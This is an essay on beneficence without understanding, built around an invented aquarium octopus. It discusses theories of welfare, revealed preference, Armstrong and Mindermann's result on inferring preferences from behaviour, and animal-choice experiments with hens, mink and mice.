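# Can We Be Good to Another Creature by Acting on What It Seems to Want, Without Understanding It?

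## What would it mean to be good to someone without understanding them?

*The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how David Hume saw benevolence as central to human nature and how John Stuart Mill based all of morality on promoting happiness. Immanuel Kant thought kindly feeling had no moral worth in itself, but he too held that everyone has a duty to help others according to their means. Parents, nurses, vets and zookeepers help infants, patients and animals that cannot explain what they need. Often they can only go by behaviour, such as what the one they are helping reaches for or pushes away, and the question is how much good they can do with that alone.

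In an invented case, a keeper at a small aquarium looks after an octopus that lives in a clay pot. The octopus drags stones and shells across the mouth of the pot whenever the lamp over the tank is on, and leaves it clear when the lamp is off. After watching this for two weeks, the keeper has no idea why the lamp matters but takes it away, and the octopus stops blocking the pot.

The story is plausible. Mather (2022), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, reports that octopuses spend around 70% of their active period in shelter, prefer the shelter dark, and fill in an entrance that is too wide with small rocks and the shells of their prey. Modern Aquarium (2009), a hobbyists' magazine, described Otto, a six-month-old octopus in Coburg, Germany, who shorted out his aquarium's entire electrical system by squirting water at the 2,000-watt spotlight above his tank. The staff believed that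 the bright light annoyed him, but he may just as well have been bored.

In the invented case, the keeper is the helper, the one who acts for another's good, and the octopus is the recipient. She wants the octopus to be better off for its own sake, which is benevolence. Beneficence is actually doing another good, whatever the motive. The two usually go together, as they did when the Good Samaritan tended a man whom robbers had left half dead, but either can occur without the other. Moran (2016), in *Bilateral Benevolence*, recalls Machiavelli's advice that a prince should keep his people contented strictly in order to stay in power. A prince who follows this advice does his subjects good without benevolence. The keeper, though benevolent, has harmed the octopus if the lamp had been warming the water and the octopus needed the warmth.

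Not all writers use the words this way. Cullity (2007), in *Beneficence*, defines beneficence as appropriately furthering the welfare of others *because* it is their welfare, which excludes good done by accident. He also records an older, broader use that covers doing good generally. The broader use suits the octopus case better, since it lets someone ask whether the keeper did any good before asking why she did it.

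### What the keeper knows

"Understanding" also covers several things, and the keeper has them in very unequal amounts.

The keeper has some predictive understanding, which is knowing what the recipient will do and what its signals reliably go with. She knows that the octopus puts its stones up when the lamp is on and takes them down when it is off, but she can't say what it would do under a dimmer bulb or a red one. *Cephalopods in neuroscience*, a 2014 review that covers the care of octopuses and their relatives in laboratories, recommends red light or a weak lamp for watching the animals at night, because it lowers the risk of disturbing them, so a red bulb might work. But *Neural responses to light stimulation in the octopus arm* (2025) reports that the nerve cord running down the arm responds to red light as well as to green and blue. When the skin was removed from the side of the arm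 away from the suckers, the responses to red and green disappeared and the response to blue weakened. This doesn't contradict the review's advice, since a nerve can respond without the animal minding, but the keeper would have to try the red bulb to find out how her octopus reacts.

The same experiment shows how little experiential understanding the keeper has, meaning knowledge of what the recipient's life is like from the inside. The octopus's arms detect light without help from its eyes. The keeper can remember squinting under a strong lamp, but she has never had an arm that registers green, and she can't learn from that memory what it is like, or whether it is like anything.

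Evaluative understanding means seeing what the recipient finds good in the thing it pursues. Here the keeper has several candidates and no way to choose between them. The octopus might value the dark itself. *Novel object recognition in Octopus maya* (2023) states that a den must protect the animal from light, and reports that having such a den made its octopuses more willing to come out and explore. The octopus might value safety, since Mather notes that a boneless animal can squeeze through a gap too small for its competitors. It might be guarding eggs, since brooding females stop hunting and sometimes seal themselves in completely. The keeper's octopus opens up again when the lamp goes off, which counts against eggs. Or it might value the building. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses* (2025) describes animals that were each given at least one den, yet some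 rearranged the rock and other items in their tanks to make their own.

Someone can be very good at predicting a creature and still lack this last kind of understanding. In one experiment that Mather describes, octopuses chose crabs over clams by four to one, although crabs took more energy to prepare and eat and provided less. Anyone who has read that result can predict what an octopus will pick without knowing why. Mather suggests that crabs may provide trace nutrients or simply taste good, but admits that "we have no way of asking the octopus".

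Knowing what someone's experience is like is also different from seeing the point of their choice, and a person can do either without the other. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, retells the story that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. A nurse who had lived through the same pain might know exactly what he was feeling and still find the refusal baffling, while a colleague who had never been seriously ill might see the point of it at once.

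### Three rules and two objections

According to the position under test, the keeper doesn't need much more than she has. She can be good to the octopus by following three rules:

1. Give the recipient what it chooses.
2. Stop when it resists.
3. Do not exploit it.

The rule about choice relies on apparent desire, meaning what a recipient seems to want, judging by its behaviour or signals. The keeper could gather evidence more systematically by offering the octopus a lit den and a dark one every evening for a month and recording which it entered. This would give her a revealed preference, a ranking of options inferred from an agent's choices. She would still have to infer a desire from that ranking, and she could get it wrong.

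The rule about resistance relies on dissent, which is refusal shown in a recipient's behaviour. Assent is willing acceptance shown in the same way. Neither is consent in the medical or legal sense, because an octopus that climbs onto the keeper's hand does not intend to waive a right. As stated, the rule also forbids paternalism, which is overriding a creature's will for its own good. If a wounded octopus clamps itself into its pot when the keeper comes to treat it, the rule requires her to withdraw her hand. Many people who like the rule will want an exception for cases like this.

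The third rule is needed because a helper can keep the other two and still behave badly. Suppose the keeper uses crab to lure the octopus into a harshly lit display tank whenever a paying crowd arrives. The octopus chooses the crab and never struggles, and it may even be better fed than its neighbours. The keeper could still be exploiting it, because exploitation is taking unfair advantage of another, which can happen even when the other gains.

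One objection is that such help is incomplete. The keeper can act on what the octopus shows her, but much of what matters to an octopus never shows up as a choice between things she has thought to offer. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025) reports that octopuses and their relatives need precise levels of oxygen, acidity and salinity, and may become agitated and ink frequently when the water is wrong. The keeper can then see that something is wrong, but not what she needs to change. Food is harder still. According to the same review, nobody yet understands the animals' metabolism and nutritional needs well enough to formulate a complete diet for them, so an octopus could accept all the food it was given and still slowly become ill.

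The other objection is that the keeper can't be good to the octopus without understanding it. On this view, she must have some idea of what the octopus's good is in order to want it. Otherwise she only wants the stones to stop moving. A related worry is that if compassion requires empathy, people may be unable to feel it for beings very different from themselves. *On compassion* (2022), a COMPASS Project working paper on attitudes to animals, quotes Caouette and Price (2018) on this point. They don't endorse the premise that compassion requires empathy, and they observe that Buddhist thinkers describe a universal compassion that doesn't need it. But some accounts of benevolence do treat understanding as part of it, and on those accounts the keeper isn't benevolent, however gentle she is.

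People wrongly treat these two complaints as one. The charge of incompleteness is about beneficence, and it is a matter of degree. If the octopus lives long and stays healthy under the three rules, the charge looks weaker, at least for that tank, and if the octopus sickens, the charge looks stronger. The charge of impossibility is mainly about benevolence, and the octopus's good health doesn't count against it. Someone who makes this charge can accept that the animal is thriving and attribute this to luck or good management.

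A critic can accept either charge and reject the other. Partial help is still help, so the keeper might miss a great deal and still be kind. Conversely, a switch that cuts the power whenever a stone moves might serve the octopus perfectly, but nobody would call it benevolent.

### What the lamp has to do with welfare

Whether taking the lamp away did the octopus any good depends partly on facts about octopuses and partly on what welfare is. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes *for* the one who lives it. *Well-Being*, another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting. Similarly, bright light over a tank may be excellent for the visitors, whether or not it is good for the animal. Parfit's division of theories of welfare into three families is now standard.

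Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. For them, the keeper helped the octopus only if its experience was better in the dark than under the lamp. *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) cites experiments in which severed octopus arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine, and argues that if an arm can do this with no brain attached, such reactions are no evidence of felt pain. Mather also declines to read feeling into every reaction. She looks for choices that an animal has learned and that influence its later decisions in a complex situation. Fetching stones to wall up a door looks more like such a choice than like a flinch, although elaborate behaviour doesn't prove feeling either.

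Desire theorists hold that a creature's life goes well to the extent that the creature gets what it wants. The view owes much of its popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. It fits naturally with the rule of giving a creature what it chooses. If the octopus wanted the light gone, then removing the lamp was good for it, whether or not the light felt unpleasant. But if it wanted a wall to build, removing the lamp may have taken away its reason for building. Many desire theorists appeal to idealised desire, meaning what an agent would want if it were better informed or had reflected more. This gives a friend some basis for deciding how to help a person, but nobody knows what lighting a well-informed octopus would want.

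Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. They tend to write their lists for people. Cullity's includes friendship and community, enjoyment, achievement, and knowledge worth having, but friendship and community mean little to an animal as solitary as most octopuses. Perfectionism, one version of the theory, is easier to apply to other animals. It holds that what is good for a creature is whatever perfects its nature. Some biologists judge welfare in a way perfectionists could accept: *Effects of Environmental Enrichment on the Behavior of Octopus vulgaris* (2023) counts camouflage patterns on the skin as a sign that an octopus is doing well. On this view, the lamp was bad for the octopus if it kept the animal from living as octopuses live, and it would stay bad even if the octopus stopped objecting, which could easily happen. *Cephalopods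 in neuroscience* reports that the great majority of octopuses adapt to changes of lighting in captivity, but adds that researchers still need to find out whether markedly unnatural light harms their welfare.

Desire theorists and objective list theorists can approve of the same act but disagree about why it is good. In Parfit's example, a desire theory holds that being deceived is bad for people because they want not to be deceived, while an objective list theory holds that they want not to be deceived because it is bad for them. Likewise, the dark may be good for the octopus because the octopus wants it, or the octopus may want the dark because it is good.

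Philosophers also disagree about whether a single theory of welfare must apply to both the keeper and the octopus. The most common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls invariabilism, is that the same theory applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly. Others, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued that humans and other animals may need different theories. If they are right, the keeper could have a correct theory of her own welfare and still make a mistake by applying it to the octopus.

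Stephen Darwall's account, as Cullity describes it, reverses the inquiry by starting from the attitude of caring for someone and working out from there what welfare is. Welfare is roughly what one ought to want for the other's sake, insofar as one cares. The keeper already cares, but she would still have to decide what to want for an octopus.

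## Can a desire be read from behaviour alone?

After a month of lit and dark dens, the keeper would have a list of choices, but she would still have to infer a desire from it. Some economists have tried to skip that inference. When Paul Samuelson took up the problem in 1938, economists explained what people bought by their preferences, or by utility, a number for how much someone values a thing. Nobody knew how to measure utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Samuelson set out to get rid of it and work only from restrictions on choices that anyone can observe.

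Economists now call Samuelson's main restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone chooses one option when a second is also available, the axiom requires that they never choose the second when the first is available. Suppose the keeper offers crab and clam on Monday, and the octopus takes the crab. On Tuesday she offers crab, clam and mussel. If the octopus now takes the clam, it breaks the axiom, because it chose crab over clam on Monday and the crab is available again. It can take the crab or the mussel without breaking the axiom. Samuelson had shoppers in mind, whose options depend on prices. Someone who bought one basket of goods when she could have afforded another may switch to the other only when she can no longer afford the first.

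An octopus's choices could satisfy the axiom for many different reasons. An octopus that takes the crab on both days might love crab, or it might be frightened of clams and mussels. It might also take whatever lies nearest its pot, if the keeper always happens to put the crab there. An octopus that always picked the food it liked least would satisfy the axiom too.

The weak axiom also misses some inconsistent choices. An octopus could take crab over clam, clam over mussel and mussel over crab, each time from a choice of two, without violating it. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* explains that Houthakker's strong axiom rules out such cycles by covering chains of choices. Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a shopper's choices satisfy the strong axiom, there is a utility function that fits them. Samuelson had wanted to do without utility, but his successors ended up with a way to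 construct it from choices.

Some economists go further and hold that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. On that definition, the keeper can't be wrong about what her octopus prefers, since preferring crab just means taking it. But she wants to know what the octopus is after, and she can't learn that from a definition. Beck, who argues against the view, discusses a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. Someone who saw her only on ordinary days would conclude that she prefers coffee to tea. That conclusion would fit every choice they had seen, but anyone who relied on it would bring her coffee before an important meeting, when she wants tea.

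### What the chooser believes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. One of his main reasons is that people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be wrong. Given suitable false beliefs, a person could make any choice, whatever their preferences.

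Hausman accepts that an observer who knows a person's beliefs can easily infer her preference from her choice. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks that knowing her beliefs isn't enough. An investor may want the highest return, believe that a soybean fund will provide it, and still buy a different fund because she makes a mistake with the order or an emotion takes over at the last moment. An observer who knew her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she wanted lower returns.

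The keeper is worse off than the investor's observer, because she doesn't know what the octopus believes. If it goes into the lit den one evening, it may like the light, or it may not have noticed that the other den was dark. She could work out either its beliefs or its desires from its behaviour if she already knew the other. Defining beliefs as patterns of behaviour doesn't solve this because, as Beck points out, she would need to know the desires to find the pattern.

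Donald Davidson's solution, developed from an idea of his teacher, W. V. O. Quine, was to assign beliefs and desires together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's translator, who faces speakers of an unknown language and has only their behaviour and what is happening around them to go on. Quine concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct. Davidson's version, which he called radical interpretation, relies heavily on a principle of charity. Another entry in the same encyclopedia, *Donald Davidson*, divides the principle into coherence, the assumption that the other's beliefs, desires and actions mostly make sense together, and correspondence, the assumption that the other's beliefs about its surroundings are mostly true. If the keeper makes both assumptions about her octopus, a month of evenings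 in the dark den is good evidence that it wants the dark, or something that comes with the dark.

Davidson thought that nobody could attribute beliefs without charity. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, in his view, attributing beliefs correctly takes sensitivity to norms of coherence and rationality. These norms describe how a thinker *ought* to reason, so the interpreter is using a standard that she didn't get from watching behaviour. Davidson also held that only creatures that communicate with others can think. A keeper who extends charity to a solitary octopus is therefore applying his method to an animal that he would probably have said had no beliefs.

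### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching what they do. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the observer being a machine or the observed creature being human.

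Armstrong and Mindermann divide whatever produces a creature's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the creature wants by giving a score to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the creature's skill, bias and clumsiness. The observer has to infer both p and R from π alone. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that she knows π completely, so she already knows what the creature would do in every situation and can't learn more by watching it longer.

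Their first result is that *every* reward function fits the octopus's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Suppose the reward function is one on which the octopus wants above all to be eaten, and the planner produces the octopus's actual behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Together they fit everything the octopus has ever done or will do. The proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial.

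Nobody would take that planner seriously, and the obvious response is to look for the simplest explanation instead. Most of the paper is about why this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. No explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself, because anyone who has the explanation can run it and get the behaviour. So an explanation that adds almost nothing to that program is about as simple as an explanation can be. They describe three that qualify:

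- A creature of pure habit. Every action scores zero, and it just behaves as it does.
- A perfectly rational creature. Whatever it actually does scores one, everything else scores zero, and it always takes the action with the highest score.
- A perfectly perverse creature. Whatever it actually does scores minus one, everything else scores zero, and it always takes the action with the lowest score.

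A similar trick works on the true explanation, whatever that is. Suppose the octopus wants shelter and is fairly good at finding it. We could put a minus sign in front of every score, so that it wants exposure, and another in the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of what it wants. The two changes cancel out, and the octopus behaves exactly as before. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it differs by only two minus signs, and which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language. A helper who believed the reversed explanation would take away the octopus's pot, thinking that the octopus wanted to be exposed.

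Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that a helper who assumes nothing about the planner has no safe course. Whatever she does, some reward function fits the behaviour and makes her fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these odd explanations are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the true one is more complicated, so that step is weaker than the rest of the argument. They argue that any sensible account of a person has to record many details of that person's biases. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to include how much the digits had biased their offers for each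 kind of good.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the true explanation could be complicated and still be the simplest one available. If the octopus's behaviour comes from wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, the shortest program for that behaviour may work the same way. The "pure habit" explanation would then contain the true one plus a little more, so a search for the simplest explanation would find the true one first. Physicists could likewise replace their laws with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Even if this objection rules out the pure habit explanation, it does little to rule out the reversed goal, because reversing the goal adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

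### Eighty runs to the left

Suppose the keeper builds a forked tunnel, with a crab at the end of the left path and a clam at the end of the right, and the octopus goes left in 80 of 100 runs. Armstrong and Mindermann model creatures that always do the same thing in the same situation, but they note that their setting can also represent behaviour that merely looks random, so the theorem still applies to this octopus.

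One explanation is that it prefers crab and chooses a little carelessly. A standard formula for careless choice, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use for one of their two models of a learner, makes the chance of going left

e^(βL) / (e^(βL) + e^(βR))

Here L and R are how much the octopus values the left and right paths, and β measures how reliably it picks the better one. If β is zero, it is equally likely to pick either path, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the better one. For the formula to give 80%, β times the difference between L and R must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

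The keeper can't tell which combination of β and difference in value produced that 1.39. If β is 1, crab is worth 1.39 more than clam, and if β is 10, it is worth only 0.139 more. An octopus that strongly prefers crab but chooses sloppily therefore behaves the same as one that mildly prefers it and chooses carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want from the routes they take, describes the same ambiguity between the size of a reward and the amount of noise.

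Another explanation is that the octopus wants the clam but makes a systematic mistake. Perhaps the pump pushes water through the tunnel so that the smell of the clam comes out of the left path. An octopus that followed the smell would then go the wrong way on most runs.

The animal might also have no preference. It may turn left four times out of five only because it got used to turning left in its last tank, and then eat whatever it finds.

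All three explanations give the same probability, about 10%, to exactly 80 left turns in 100 runs. If the keeper starts out 70% confident in the preference for crab, 10% in the mistake and 20% in the habit, she should end with the same figures, even after another million runs at 80%. But the right explanation matters if she has to close one path for good. Closing the right-hand path would suit an octopus that prefers crab and make no difference to one acting from habit, but it would prevent an octopus that wants clam from ever reaching one again.

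### Swapping the dishes

The keeper can vary the options instead of repeating the same experiment. If she swaps the two dishes so that the clam is on the left, an octopus that prefers crab should go left on only 20% of runs. So should an octopus that wants clam and follows its smell, because the pump now brings that smell out of the right-hand path. An octopus that goes left out of habit should still do so on 80% of runs. If the octopus goes left 20 times in the next 100 runs, the odds against the habit grow by a factor of 4 to the power of 60, which is more than a trillion trillion trillion. The keeper is then 87.5% confident in the preference and 12.5% confident in the mistake.

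She can also change what the animal knows. She puts the dishes back where they were and replaces the tunnel with a clear one, so the octopus can see both foods before it chooses. An octopus that already knew where the crab was should carry on as before, while one that was following the smell of clam should switch to the right.

| Explanation | Runs to the left at first | With the dishes swapped | With a clear tunnel |
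|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers crab, chooses carelessly | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Wants clam, misled by smell | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Turns left from habit | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want the money and think she will win because Bob is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think he will because he is betting so confidently. These goals are opposites, but either would lead her to call. Someone who watched her play when she already knew Bob's hand could probably tell which goal she had.

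The keeper can also make the crab harder to reach. Suppose she fits a flap across the left-hand path and finds that the octopus goes left half the time when the flap takes three seconds to push open. On the careless-choice formula, crab is then worth more than clam by three seconds of pushing. This also separates strength of preference from carelessness, because β must be 1.39 divided by 3, or about 0.46 per second. The keeper can then predict that a six-second flap will reduce left-hand runs to 20%, and check. This only works if pushing is a burden to the octopus and each second of it subtracts the same amount from the value of the crab. Researchers who study laboratory animals have relied a good deal on tests like this.

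All these experiments add to the keeper's predictive understanding, but she needs some of that understanding to design them. She has to know that an octopus might be responding to the side, the smell or the food before she can swap the right things, and a clear tunnel helps only if the octopus can see what is in the dishes. She also can't rely on the old results in place of new experiments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that an observer can only partly infer an agent's picture of how its world works from its past behaviour, which limits what the observer can predict once conditions change.

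### What the keeper still has to assume

Suppose the octopus behaves in every test as if it prefers crab. It could still prefer clam, enjoy pushing flaps, and have a planner that always favours whatever it values less. That octopus would make the same choices in every series of runs, however the dishes, tunnels and flaps were arranged. The experiments can rule out a left-turning habit or a misleading smell because each is a specific explanation that covers only some situations. They can't rule out the reversed goal, or a "habit" that includes the right response to every experiment, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assumed an observer who has the results of every experiment.

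Recent research examines which assumptions an observer needs to infer desires from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an observer can learn enough to imitate an expert without being able to identify what the expert wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion even for an observer who knows how the creature turns its goals into actions. Such an observer could suppose that the octopus feels pleasure on entering the tunnel and equal displeasure on leaving it. If the octopus values later feelings as much as present ones, the two cancel whenever it goes all the way through, so the observer would predict the same choices with or without them. But if the keeper had to shut the octopus in halfway, she couldn't tell from its choices whether it liked being there.

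Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider creatures that are still learning what they like, such as an octopus in a new tunnel. They first assume only that the creature's average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can then learn which option is best, but can't count on learning how much better it is. They then assume instead that the creature settles into choosing by the careless-choice formula. In that case, an observer who knows β and fixes the total of the options' values can recover each value.

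The two assumptions give different answers for the tunnel. If crab were better than clam by any fixed amount, an octopus that went right on 20% of runs forever would lose that amount on an average of one run in five, and its average shortfall would never shrink to zero. So if the octopus does improve in this sense, a steady 80% of left turns means that it has no preference between the two. Under the careless-choice formula with β at 1, the same 80% means that it values crab 1.39 more than clam. The keeper can't choose between these readings by counting more left turns, because the count is what she is trying to interpret.

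People can work out what others want, and they tend to agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

Biology alone doesn't supply such assumptions. Animals have to eat to survive, but natural selection acts on what they do, so it wouldn't remove an octopus that wanted to starve but always acted against that desire. Such an octopus would eat as well as any other and leave as many young. To rule it out, the keeper has to draw on her own experience of eating because she wants food, and assume that other animals are built along similar lines. This takes a little experiential understanding, which is harder to extend to an octopus than to a dog.

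She might object that the reversed octopus is just the ordinary one under another description. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly argues that temperature is real even though people choose how to mark a thermometer's scale, and could give hotter things higher or lower numbers. The commenter concludes that a helper should aim at the actual preferences and not worry about the numbers. This is good advice if the helper knows whether higher numbers mean hotter or colder, but a helper who gets this backwards will heat a room that is already too hot.

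Predicting a creature's behaviour isn't enough to show a helper what it wants. In another post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong describes rival sets of preferences as "prediction-identical" when they lead to the same forecasts. Someone who only wants to forecast can use any of them, but a helper has to act on one, so she needs some view about which things the creature is after and which of its choices are mistakes.

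Much can depend on that view, as Mather's octopuses show. They preferred crabs to clams, although the crabs gave them less energy for more work. If a keeper assumes that an octopus hunts for energy, then her own octopus is making a systematic mistake when it chooses crabs on 80 runs out of 100, and she would help it by putting out clams. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this kind of assumption about humans, since people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. If she assumes instead that an octopus can enjoy a taste, the same 80 runs look like a preference, and she should put out crabs. She would predict the next run equally well under either assumption. To choose between crabs and clams, she needs some idea of what an octopus could find good in a crab, which is the beginning of evaluative understanding.

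## How well do animals' choices guide the people who look after them?

A keeper choosing between crab and clam for an octopus is in much the same position as the people who once chose floors for Britain's caged hens. In 1965 the Brambell Committee, which the government had asked to look into the welfare of intensively farmed animals, advised against fine hexagonal wire because it thought the thin wire was bad for the birds' feet. It recommended a heavier mesh. When Hughes and Black (1973) let hens choose between floors, the hens preferred the fine wire. A likely reason is that it supports a hen's foot at more points.

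The committee's members meant well and knew more about farm animals than most people do, but they may have imagined standing on thin wire themselves, as anyone might. Hughes and Black showed they were wrong by letting hens choose, and didn't need to know what wire feels like to a hen.

An animal's later choices can also reveal something that it couldn't show at the time. Dawkins (2017), in *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, describes an experiment on electro-immobilisation, which some shearers used to stop sheep struggling. The immobilised sheep couldn't resist, but they learned to avoid the place where it had happened, much more strongly than a place where they had only been sheared. In another experiment she mentions, rats with arthritis chose to take drugs that relieve pain in people.

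### What a mink will pay

Researchers measure how much an animal wants something by making it harder to get, as the keeper did with her flap. The animal might have to press a lever repeatedly, cross a flooded passage or push a heavy door.

In 2001 Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough used weighted doors to find out what mink on fur farms are missing. The mink came from a line bred in captivity for over seventy generations, and they had as much food as they wanted. Each mink lived alone and could get things like toys, hay or a pool of water only by pushing through a door into the compartment that held them. According to *Using economic techniques*, an abstract about four years of this work, the doors ranged from weightless to heavier than an average mink, which weighs about two kilograms. Each weight stayed on for seven days.

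Mason and her colleagues compared the compartments in four ways. They added up the total weight a mink pushed to get into each one. They noted each compartment's reservation price, the heaviest door the mink would still open to reach it. They measured elasticity, or how sharply the mink's use of a compartment fell as the door got heavier. They also estimated consumer surplus, or how much more weight the mink would have pushed than it had to. Suppose a mink would push 1,000 grams for its first swim of the day, 600 for its second and 200 for its third, and the door weighs 200 grams. It pushes 800 grams less than it would have for the first swim, 400 less for the second and no less for the third, so its surplus is 1,200 grams.

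The pool came top on all four measures. The mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay, their next favourite, according to Science News' *Consumer survey*. When the researchers then shut them out of the pool, their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 33% according to Science News and by 50% according to Scientific American's *How to Keep Mink Happy*. Mason and colleagues report that they couldn't distinguish this rise from the one they saw when they took away the animals' food. Shutting the mink out of the hay had no such effect.

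The hormone results make the case much stronger than the pushing alone, because two different kinds of evidence agree. According to the abstract, how hard the mink would work for something also predicted how their stress hormones responded when they lost it. Nobody had to know what swimming is like for a mink to learn this, but someone had to think of offering a pool, and a person who knows how wild mink live is more likely to think of that.

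The doors also can't show why the mink want the pool. If they want to swim, a farmer has to provide deep water, but if they only want to dip their heads, a basin might be enough. *To swim or not to swim*, by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, is a review devoted to interpreting the animals' motivation for a water bath.

In a more recent experiment, *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022) kept 12 female mice in one group, each with an identity chip under its skin. The mice went one at a time through a gate into a second cage, which held all the drinks. In one corner, one nose poke at a sensor gave a mouse ten seconds of drinking. In the next corner, a mouse had to poke more often to get a different drink, and the number of pokes required rose by one every day. If a mouse didn't make enough pokes two days running, the researchers ended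 its test and gave it easily obtained water elsewhere.

They tried eight pairs of drinks:

| Drink with a rising price | Drink for one poke | Most pokes any mouse paid | Slope of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine solution | 64, when the test stopped | −0.23 |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | −1.52 |
| Water | Sour acid solution | 22 | −1.35 |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | −1.62 |
| Stronger sugar solution | Water | 13 | −1.29 |
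| Weaker sugar solution | Water | 7 or 8 | −1.09 |
| Water | Salt solution | 7 | −1.75 |
| Water | Water | 7 | −0.79 |

The slope comes from plotting the number of drinks against the number of pokes required, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the required pokes halves the number of drinks, while at −0.23 doubling them reduces drinks by only about 15%. When the alternative was quinine, 10 of the 12 mice were still making 64 pokes for plain water on the 64th day. By then each visit to the corner took them about a minute, up from 16 seconds at the start.

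Researchers usually take a shallow slope as the sign of a necessity and a steep one as the sign of a luxury. On that reading, the mice needed water (slope −0.79), which they could also get next door for one poke, more than almond milk (−1.62). Yet they gave up on the water after seven pokes and made up to 18 for the almond milk. The likely reason for the steeper slope is that they drank several times as much almond milk when it took few pokes to get, so their drinking had further to fall. Anyone who went by the slope alone would conclude that the mice cared less about almond milk, even though they worked harder for it.

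Oddly, the mice also poked seven times for water they could have had for one poke. Kahnau and colleagues point out that laboratory mice have little else to do, and treat seven pokes as roughly the work a mouse will do just to be doing something. That changes how the other numbers of pokes should be interpreted. The mice poked no more than seven times to get away from the salt solution, so they probably didn't mind it much. The researchers found this baseline with another choice test, but to explain it they needed some idea of how a laboratory mouse spends its day.

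### Healthy, and has what it wants

Marian Stamp Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, bases her definition of animal welfare on tests like these. She argues that an animal's welfare is good if the animal is healthy and has what it wants. She used to hold that welfare depended on what animals feel, but now thinks this was a mistake. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* quotes her as looking for a definition "that everyone can buy into". Such a definition would have to be acceptable even to people who doubt that hens feel anything.

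Dawkins's main reason is that people can do the same thing with or without conscious experience. They can breathe without being aware of it, and they respond to facial expressions they aren't aware of having seen. A hen running from a fox may be afraid in the way a person would be, or it may feel nothing. Dawkins doesn't deny that animals have feelings, but she argues that their welfare is too important to wait for an explanation of consciousness.

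Her definition includes wants as well as health because evolution gave animals wants that arise before harm does. An animal gets hungry long before it is in danger of starving, and it runs from a predator before it gets hurt. These wants can persist when they are no longer useful. A migratory bird in an aviary has food and is safe from predators, but in the migration season it may spend hours fluttering against the bars, and a vet might find nothing wrong with it. Wants alone aren't enough either, because animals, like people, don't always choose what is good for them in the long run.

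Knowing what an animal wants also helps researchers interpret ambiguous measurements. Stress hormones rise when an animal meets a predator, but also when it expects food or sex. Researchers can tell the two apart if they know whether the animal is trying to get to something or away from it. Knowing what an animal wants also helps test the idea that animals should behave naturally. Running from predators is natural, but Dawkins suggests finding out whether an animal would ever choose to be chased. If a hen ignores the perch that a kind farmer has put in, and is no healthier for having it, Dawkins sees little reason to think the perch does the hen any good.

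Regulators have taken up this way of thinking. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, cites Dawkins's question of whether an animal is healthy and has what it wants. It also discusses behavioural needs, which are things an animal will try to do even when it lacks the means. For example, hens on bare wire go through the motions of bathing in dust.

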